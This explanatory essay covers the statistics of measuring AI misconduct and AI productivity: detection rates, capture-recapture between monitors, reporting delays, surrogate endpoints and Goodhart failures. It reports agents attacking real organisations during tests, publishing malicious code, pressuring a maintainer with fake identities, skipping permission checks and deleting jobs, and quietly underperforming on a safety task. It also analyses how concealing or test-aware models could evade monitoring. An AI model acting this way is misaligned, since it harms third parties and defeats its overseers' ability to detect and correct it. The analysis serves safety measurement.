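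The conclusion is sensitive to the detection figures. If detection had risen from 20% to only 25%, the same reports would mean that the underlying rate had gone up by 20%. A rise to 30% would mean that the rate had not changed. So the company needs to know its detection rates fairly well to say whether its models have improved, and detection rates are hard to measure because that requires estimating how many incidents nobody found.

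Even the underlying rate of misbehaviour depends on how the model is used as well as on its disposition. If customers start giving an unchanged model harder jobs and wider access, it may misbehave more often per run.

### Deciding what counts

All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

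In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched that of the fictional target. It eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 systems ran it within about an hour. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

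How many of these cases involve a model acting against instructions depends on what is counted. A strict reader might count none, because the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. Counting the organisations attacked gives three, counting runs gives six, and counting models that recognised a real target and kept going gives one, Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's classification also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in a later assessment it described the Mythos 5 case as misaligned. The model had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model still attacked. An analyst would therefore count more misaligned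 behaviour in the later document than in the earlier one, for the same events.

### From a break-in to a database entry

Anthropic began running these tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges, and by July 2026 it had 141,006 runs to review in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But "could have obtained" is a loose description of exposure, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had a working connection. If only 1% did, the rate among those would be about one in 235.

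On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. One company's disclosure can raise the share of incidents that another detects, so a cluster of reports may only mean that several companies started looking at the same time.

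Anthropic's automated monitors read only a sample of some kinds of traffic from everyday internal use. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor covers 25% of potentially significant actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to the post. At that rate, a monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading misconduct that is visible in a single request. If the misconduct is visible in 350 separate requests, the chance of reading at least one of them is about even.

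Some incidents are discovered through the damage they cause. An Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff discovered the incident. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

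This kind of detection favours conspicuous harm, so the incidents in a database may be a poor sample of those that occur. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures look like ordinary operation. They add that organisations rarely adopt an obviously broken system at scale. If that is right, the most widely used systems will tend to be those whose failures are hardest to see, which makes it harder to compare systems by their incident counts.

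A detector can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that ended in April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so the log would have shown no flags for that traffic whether or not anyone had misused the models. These filters look for misuse by people, but an absence of flags would be just as uninformative if a detector for misconduct by models were switched off in the same way.

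An incident that someone has detected and disclosed still has to reach a database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI incidents, in which harm has occurred, and AI hazards, in which harm could plausibly occur. Its entry for the three break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, about a month after Anthropic disclosed them and more than four months after the first could have happened.

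The monitor also has an entry for the publication of Anthropic's Risk Report in August. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* classes this as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred, although its summary mentions recent cyber incidents. An AI system wrote both the summary and the classification. The entry may help someone looking for news about AI risk, but an analyst who counted each entry as an instance of misbehaviour would wrongly include the publication of a report. Such a count would also make a company that publishes more about its failures look worse than one that publishes nothing.

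### Ten runs out of 122

A controlled test avoids most of these problems because the tester knows the exposure and can read every run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally ran something close to such a test. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by agents based on seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

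Ten out of 122 runs is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%. That interval assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs contain only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval widens to between 3.6% and 18%.

The 8% also averages over very different models:

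| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% (rule of three) |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, about 26 runs would have involved unsanctioned action at the same rates, instead of 10. So the overall figure depends on the mix of models, just as Waymo's overall reduction depends on the mix of cities.

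The 8% and 21% figures don't measure how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear to the agent that success required going beyond the intended task. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, so the agents exceeded the scope of the test without breaking an explicit rule. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but AISI agrees.

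Converting the test rate into a rate for ordinary use requires knowing how often ordinary use resembles the test. Suppose models misbehave in 8% of runs like AISI's and never in any other run. There will be 8 incidents per million ordinary runs if one in 10,000 is like AISI's, and 800 if one in 100 is. Nobody has published that proportion, and models may also misbehave in situations that look nothing like a hacking test.

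The test is much better evidence that the behaviour is possible. It also compares models under similar conditions, although the agents' use of each other's accounts weakens the comparison. Mythos 5 probably acted this way more readily than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two monitors and the cases both missed

Outside controlled tests, analysts can sometimes use capture-recapture to estimate how many incidents nobody found. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see what proportion of a second catch is marked. The method can be applied to any two searches of the same population.

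Suppose two monitors check the same month of AI traffic. The first finds 40 cases of misconduct, the second finds 30, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The second monitor therefore found 12 of the first one's 40 cases, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all cases, its own 30 must be 30% of the total:

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the monitors found 58 different cases (40 + 30 − 12), so they both missed about 42. With an overlap this small, chance alone makes the total uncertain by about a third in either direction.

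The method assumes that both monitors search the same set of cases, that the analyst can tell when two records describe the same case, and that one monitor finding a case doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. It also assumes that at least one monitor is equally likely to find every case.

Misconduct varies a lot in how visible it is, so this last assumption will often fail. Suppose there are really 200 cases, 50 blatant and 150 subtle. The first monitor catches 50% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones. The second catches 45% and 5%. On average the first finds 25 + 15 = 40 cases, the second finds 22.5 + 7.5 = 30, and they share 11.25 + 0.75 = 12. These are the same numbers as before, but the true total is twice the estimate. The monitors overlap so much because both are much better at finding blatant cases than subtle ones.

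Anthropic's monitors would break the independence assumption by design. One reads only what the model writes. The other also reads the prompts, and it checks everything the first one flags. This is sensible for catching misconduct, but it inflates the overlap, so the calculation would underestimate the total. An analyst could avoid this bias by using only the cases that the second monitor found in its own random sample.

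Overlap can also be misleadingly low. If one monitor mainly covers coding agents and the other mainly covers customer service, few cases can appear on both lists, and the estimate will be too high. A third monitor helps reveal such patterns because the analyst can compare estimates from different pairs. But the estimates will still leave out any cases that every monitor is certain to miss, however many monitors there are.

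### Incidents that are still on their way

Recent months nearly always look better than they were, because some of their incidents haven't come to light yet. The delay varied widely in 2026:

| Incident | Happened | Found | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent reaches an Australian government portal | June | August | September |
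| Agents in AISI's test target real people | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August |

A count of June's incidents made in July would have missed the Australian case, as would one made in August.

Epidemiologists face the same delay during outbreaks. They correct for it by dividing the number of cases reported so far by the share that usually arrives within that time. In this invented example, an analyst makes the correction at the end of September:

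| Month of incident | Reported so far | Share usually reported by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| July | 6 | 50% | 12 |
| August | 3 | 20% | 15 |

The reports suggest that incidents have fallen by more than half since June, but the corrected figures suggest that they have risen by half.

The August estimate is fragile. Three reports are consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, and dividing those limits by 20% gives a range of 3 to 44 incidents. The correction also assumes that delays stay the same from month to month. If companies have started finding incidents faster, so that 40% of August's are already public, the estimate drops to 7.5 and the rise disappears.

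Anthropic's review in July was a change of this kind. It found an April incident after about three months, but it would have found one from mid-July within about ten days. An analyst using a spring estimate of the usual delay would now overcorrect.

An analyst who estimates the usual reporting delay by averaging over all incidents known so far will underestimate it, because recent incidents that take a long time to surface are not yet in the data. Her correction for late reports will then be too small. She can avoid this by using only months old enough for nearly all their reports to have arrived. Even then, the corrected count leaves out incidents that nobody ever reports.

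### When a model hides its misconduct

Capture-recapture and delay correction both rely on incidents that people have found, so they are of little use against a model that conceals what it does.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, 100 of which are disposed to serious misconduct. Of those, 50 misbehave openly, and a year of monitoring catches 90% of them. The other 50 conceal their misconduct, and monitoring catches only 12%. Monitoring also raises a false alarm about 10% of the 900 harmless models. By the end of the year, the models with clean records are:

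- 5 that misbehave openly
- 44 that conceal their misconduct
- 810 that are harmless

By Bayes' rule, a clean record lowers the probability that a model is disposed to misconduct from 10% to 5.7%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from ruling out open misconduct, and the probability that the model is a concealer rises from 5% to 5.1%. A longer record wouldn't help much, because a concealed incident may never enter it. The rule of three works for crashes because a crash is recorded when it happens.

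Much of the case in Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 rests on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to act. If the claim is true, few misbehaving models could keep a clean record, so a clean record is good evidence that a model is not misbehaving.

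The report also argues that a model trying to cause catastrophic harm would probably need several attempts, that many of these would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and that it would catch at least one. With *k* attempts, a share *m* of activity under monitoring, and a chance *d* of detecting a monitored attempt:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *md*)^*k*

With illustrative values of one half for both *m* and *d*, the chance is 94% for ten attempts. The formula assumes that attempts fall on monitored and unmonitored activity at random. A model that could tell the difference would keep to unmonitored activity, and the chance would drop towards zero however many attempts it made. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps, but adds that its models didn't mention these gaps when asked to guess the most important weaknesses.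 This is only weak reassurance, because a model that planned to exploit the gaps would have a reason not to mention them.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, but he doubts that the evidence shows it. The evidence comes from tests, and a model with such capabilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose. Anthropic accepts that if the models do have these capabilities, many of its other claims fail too.

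He also asks how Anthropic can be confident of noticing serious misconduct when it found the three break-ins only through a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. He overstates the case slightly by writing that Claude had open access to the internet 141,006 times, when Anthropic wrote only that Claude could have obtained access. But his objection holds, because the transcripts recorded the break-ins in plain language and nobody acted on them for up to three months. Reading more transcripts would work for open misconduct, since the evidence was easy to find once Anthropic looked, but it wouldn't do much about the 44 concealers in the example.

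thezvi is also sceptical of the argument about repeated attempts. Anthropic already detects and tolerates minor forms of misalignment, and the dangerous form might not look any different from these. He expects models to try some strategies only when they are likely to succeed, perhaps long after they become able to. A model that waits in this way makes fewer attempts. With the illustrative numbers above, the chance of catching a single attempt is 25% instead of 94%.

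thezvi disagrees with Anthropic most sharply about undiscovered misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour. Anthropic thinks it would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm even then. He replies that the company has probably done nothing to limit a problem it hasn't detected. This seems right for measures aimed at the problem itself, although general precautions, such as restricting what models can access, don't depend on knowing about it.

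Anthropic and thezvi disagree less about the overall rating than these objections suggest. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cyber incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi thinks the risk is at least "low" and would lean towards "medium".

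The Risk Report also disclosed a problem with the models' written reasoning, which Anthropic's monitors rely on heavily. During training, a model's reasoning is not supposed to reach the process that scores its work, because the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well rather than reasoning that shows what it is doing. A series of errors exposed the reasoning anyway, in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, but it has seen no sign that the reasoning became less truthful.

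In one mild case of hidden non-compliance, Anthropic asked Claude, as part of a safety experiment, to devise new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and it didn't make this clear. Staff discovered this three days later when they read the notebook by hand. Someone who checked only whether Claude was working on the task would have found nothing wrong. thezvi thinks Claude had understandable reasons to be reluctant and should have been free to refuse openly.

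A company can measure part of its detection rate by having people try to evade its monitors. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March doing this to Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Such exercises can give a detection rate that doesn't depend on how the models themselves behave. But that rate applies to tricks that people thought of, and a capable model might use others.

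## Checking faster measures against the late outcome

A company that has people try to evade its monitors gets a detection rate within weeks, but it may take months or years to learn how much real misconduct the monitors missed. Benchmark scores and staff surveys also arrive early. When a company uses early measures like these to predict a later outcome, it is using them as surrogates. Once the late outcome is known, analysts can check whether the surrogate predicted it. The result may come too late for the original decision, but it can inform later ones because the company will probably use the same surrogate again.

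### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians have worked on this check for decades, because a drug trial that waits for deaths can take years. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test for an effect of the treatment on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, and read the vertical bar as "given":

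P(*S* | *Z*) = P(*S*) if and only if P(*T* | *Z*) = P(*T*)

In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the true outcome unchanged. Prentice also gave a condition that researchers can check in trial data. The surrogate has to help predict the outcome, and:

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

If we know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient had shouldn't improve our prediction of the outcome. This requirement is much stricter than a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome, because the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

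Suppose a company replaces its old AI coding tool with a new one. The surrogate is whether a piece of code passes its tests on the day, and the true outcome is whether it still works six months later. (Engineers repair code that fails, so some of it works too.) These figures are invented:

| | Old tool | New tool, condition holds | New tool, condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes its tests | 60% | 80% | 80% |
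| Passing code that still works after six months | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Failing code that still works after six months | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| All code that still works after six months | 70% | 80% | 60% |

An analyst who knows the 90% and the 40% from the old tool's records would predict 80% for the new tool. That prediction is correct in the middle column. In the last column, test scores rise just as much and passing code still lasts better than failing code, but less of the code works in the end. This could happen if the new tool writes code that passes the tests but does little else well.

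She can't tell the two columns apart until she has six months of results from the new tool, and the surrogate was supposed to save her that wait. A surrogate can therefore be validated only on treatments that somebody has already followed to the end, so applying it to a new treatment is an extrapolation.

The check can also give the wrong answer. If the new tool gets harder pieces of code through the tests, and hard pieces break more often whoever writes them, then passing code will break more often under the new tool even if the tool does no harm. A trial may also be too small to reveal that the condition fails.

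### A better surrogate and more deaths

The last column of the table shows the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is correlated with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

The best-known real case comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, patients who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them in the expectation that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo. Before assigning anyone at random, its researchers gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so they knew the surrogate responded in these patients. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the deaths after an average of ten months:

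| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on the placebo, which is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were of the kind the drugs were meant to prevent.

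The usual explanation has two parts. Extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, so suppressing them leaves the damage in place. The drugs can also affect the outcome directly by provoking dangerous rhythms, which a count of extra beats doesn't capture. Both problems have counterparts in AI. For instance, a company might train a model until it stops behaving badly in tests, but remove only the visible sign of a bad disposition.

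The paradox can also arise when the treatment improves the surrogate in one group of people but the surrogate matters only in another. For example, a tool might raise test scores mostly for throwaway scripts, which don't need to last, while introducing subtle faults into the code that customers use.

### Combining several early measures

If one early measure misses part of the effect, several may catch more of it. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine early measures into a single prediction of the late outcome. They fit the prediction to past cases for which both the early measures and the late outcome are known, and then apply it to a newer trial:

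index = average late outcome among past cases with the same early measures

estimated late effect = average index with treatment − average index without it

Suppose the company's old projects show that the percentage of code still working after a year is about 20 + 0.4 × (percentage passing its tests) + 0.5 × (percentage that a second engineer can explain). The new tool raises the percentage passing tests from 60 to 80 but lowers the percentage a second engineer can explain from 70 to 50. The index, which is the percentage this formula predicts will still work after a year, falls from 79 to 77. The tool therefore looks slightly harmful, although test scores alone would have suggested a large benefit.

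The method requires a treatment assigned at random or nearly at random. It also assumes that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the measures in the index, which is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of measures. Finally, it assumes that the early measures relate to the late outcome in the same way in the newer trial as in the past cases.

Athey and colleagues tried the index on a California job-training experiment that assigned welfare recipients at random and followed their employment for nine years. They could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years using only employment rates from the first year and a half. The standard error would have been 35% smaller than with the nine-year data, an improvement that would otherwise require about 2.4 times as many people. The index is more precise because it excludes later changes in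 employment that are unrelated to the early measures.

This case was favourable because the surrogate and the outcome were the same quantity measured at different dates, and the nine-year average includes the first year and a half. The researchers also had the nine-year results to compare against.

For AI, the assumption that old relationships still hold is the hardest to defend, because the past cases come from older models. An analyst can partly test this assumption without waiting for the final outcome. If an index built on one-month measures fails to predict how the new tool's code is doing at three months, she has little reason to trust its prediction for the full year.

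### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Many companies estimate the benefit of AI by asking their staff. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, checked such estimates against measured working time. In the trial, run by METR, 16 developers proposed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After a developer described a task, the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on it. Because each task was defined beforehand, developers couldn't inflate the result by using AI to split the work into smaller pieces or write longer code. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

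| | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The interval on the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected a 24% speedup before doing the work, and afterward they still believed they had sped up by 20%, even though the slowdown was measured from hours they had logged themselves.

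Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including flaws in the experiment, and found evidence that five contributed. Several had to do with the setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects had strict quality standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The researchers therefore don't claim that AI slows developers down in general.

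The result can be turned into a correction for other surveys in more than one way, and the corrections differ for bigger claims. The developers believed that AI had cut their time to 0.80 of what it would have been, but the measured figure was 1.19. One correction is to multiply every reported time by 1.19 ÷ 0.80 = 1.49, and another is to add 39 percentage points. Both give the measured figure for the developers in the trial. In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR found a median claim of working three times as fast, which means taking a third of the time. Multiplying reduces this to a speed-up of 2.0, and adding reduces it to 1.4.

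The trial can't show which correction is better, and METR knew of no other study that had collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. METR hasn't tried to correct the much larger claims from Anthropic, whose staff said in informal polls that they worked up to 12 times as fast; according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it treated them as very weak evidence.

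The wording of the question also affects the answers. The same 349 people reported a median gain of only 1.4 to 2 times when METR asked about the value of their work instead of its speed.

### Why the follow-up was harder to run

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Measured effect of AI on time taken | Interval |
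|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning from the original trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates showed a speed-up instead of a slowdown, although both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

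Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, an average saving of 21.5%. If she keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

Time per task was also becoming harder to define. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they weren't sure how many hours to record for each.

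METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models do seem to speed developers up materially, but that this trial method is now unreliable. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, tasks chosen by the researchers, and assigning AI to whole developers instead of single tasks. Each option has a drawback. For example, tasks chosen by researchers are less like real work, and people who refuse to give up AI for one task are unlikely to give it up for all of them.

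*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the follow-up data to estimate a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference isn't noise, developers have some idea of which tasks suit AI even when they misjudge the average gain. Their forecasts could then help a company decide where to use AI, but would be a poor basis for claiming that the company's research had doubled in speed.

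### Written tests and laboratory work

By 2025, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% (Götting et al., 2025). Analysts who worry about biological weapons use scores like these as a surrogate for how much a model would help a beginner in a real laboratory, which they can't easily observe.

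*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants all had little laboratory experience. 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). With so few completions, this is weak evidence in either direction. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, and the trial would more likely than not have missed a true doubling of the completion rate.

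The researchers also pooled results across all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which allows for anything from a moderate handicap to a considerable advantage. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked, so AI may have helped people get further into the tasks without helping many more of them finish.

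The gains on written tests were larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on a set of written and coding tests from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The 3.4-fold increase is above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval for laboratory tasks, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and different tasks. One written test, which asked for long answers, showed no benefit from AI, and the group without AI scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53).

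Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A low score on the written tests can still rule a model out as a useful laboratory aid, since a model that knows little biology is unlikely to be much help there. But by 2025 the leading models all had high scores. Hong and colleagues' results also apply only to models from mid-2025 and the people who used them. Newer models may help beginners more, but the trial can't show how much more.

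### Why a validated measure decays

Suppose a surrogate passes its check. It can still stop working, because the systems or their uses change. A safety test might measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, for example. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations:

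expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In the data Yu and colleagues used, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real conversations and hateful ones 0.14%, so about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful ones per million conversations would go unrefused. If hateful requests became three times as common and the refusal rate stayed the same, the 69 would rise to about 207. A company that had calibrated its refusal score against last year's harm would miss the increase. These figures still count requests rather than harm, and Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm.

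Benchmarks can also lose their ability to separate the best models. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which the top models' scores had bunched together on 29. This had happened to 55% of the benchmarks more than five years old, but also to 43% of those less than two years old, so using recent benchmarks only partly solves the problem.

Developers also speed up the decay by optimising for the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

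**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If a company trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, that version is probably both better than average and lucky. If it scores 8 points above the average version and half the variation in scores is noise, its true advantage is likely to be about 4 points. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to fix, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Testing the chosen version again on new questions would also reveal most of the luck.

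An **extremal** failure can occur when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Among programmers writing by hand, those who write more code may well finish more software. In the GitHub data, AI tools multiplied lines of code by 17 but releases by only 1.3. A company that chose its tools by lines of code would be assuming that the pattern for handwritten code still holds at volumes nobody could type. The remedy is to collect late outcomes from the new range, as a larger sample from the old range won't help.

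The surrogate and the outcome may be correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, a system that scores a language model's answers during training. Informative answers are often long, so the reward model may learn to give long answers high scores. Training the language model to raise those scores then produces longer answers that are no better. An analyst could detect this by lengthening some answers without adding information and asking people to rate them.

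Manheim argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that causal mistakes are harder to avoid than regressional and extremal ones. Optimising cautiously helps with those two, but it helps less when someone is wrong about what causes what. He also expects causal mistakes to appear mainly after deployment, because test environments are simple enough for people to understand. The damage may become obvious only after a long delay.

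A failure is **adversarial** when the person or system being measured works against the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) was not expected to capture this effect, because the models it studied weren't capable of such strategies. By early 2026, METR was reporting that AI systems typically recognise tests and behave better in them. Retesting with fresh questions doesn't help if the model recognises those as a test too.

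Ulurmak and Kurban warn against identifying the kind from the symptom alone, since any of the four could make a score improve while the outcome doesn't. For the adversarial kind, METR is considering highly realistic simulations, though it doesn't know whether anyone can make them realistic enough. It is also looking at tools that might detect a model reasoning about being tested, and at ways for companies to track and investigate worrying behaviour in real use.

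## Making decisions when the evidence arrives late

A company that distrusts its early measures can wait for the late outcome, but its models will keep improving while it waits. Suppose a quantity doubles every *D* months and the indicator reports it *L* months late. By the time anyone sees the quantity cross a threshold, it has grown past that threshold by a factor of:

2^(*L*/*D*)

With a six-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the factor is 2^1.5, or 2.8.

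| Lag | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 64 |

Outsiders usually wait longer for evidence than the company does. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered events up to 15 July, a month before it came out. If the next report comes out six months later, the same gap as between the February and August reports, readers will learn about an event on 16 July about seven months after it happened. In that time, a quantity that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 3.4.

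A model that can handle tasks 2.8 times as long may be no more dangerous than before, or it may have just become able to do something very harmful, so the factor of 2.8 doesn't measure the increase in risk. The factor also depends on the scale. Anthropic's capability index rose by about 13.6 points a year before Mythos Preview, so at that rate it would rise by about 7 points during a six-month lag, rather than doubling.

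The formula is more useful for working out how early an alarm has to go off. If the company needs *R* months to prepare, it should set the alarm at the dangerous level divided by 2^((*L* + *R*)/*D*). With a six-month lag, three months of preparation and a four-month doubling time, the divisor is 4.8, so the alarm belongs at about a fifth of the dangerous level. (For AI research, nobody knows what the dangerous level is.)

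All of this assumes that the doubling time stays the same. Anthropic worries most about a scenario in which it shrinks sharply. thezvi quotes the Risk Report's description of automated research compounding into an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. A six-month lag would hide growth of about 32 times at the low end and 100,000 times at the high end. With a one-month lag, the hidden growth would be about 1.8 times and 6.8 times. Anthropic therefore treats its threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, as a possible early warning and not as proof that the danger is already here.

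Testing adds its own delays. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, models them using METR's data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In the simulations, evaluators who carried on as usual with a limited budget were vulnerable to substantial delays in detecting capabilities. If evaluators can afford to test each capability only every six months, for instance, a dangerous one goes unnoticed for three months on average.

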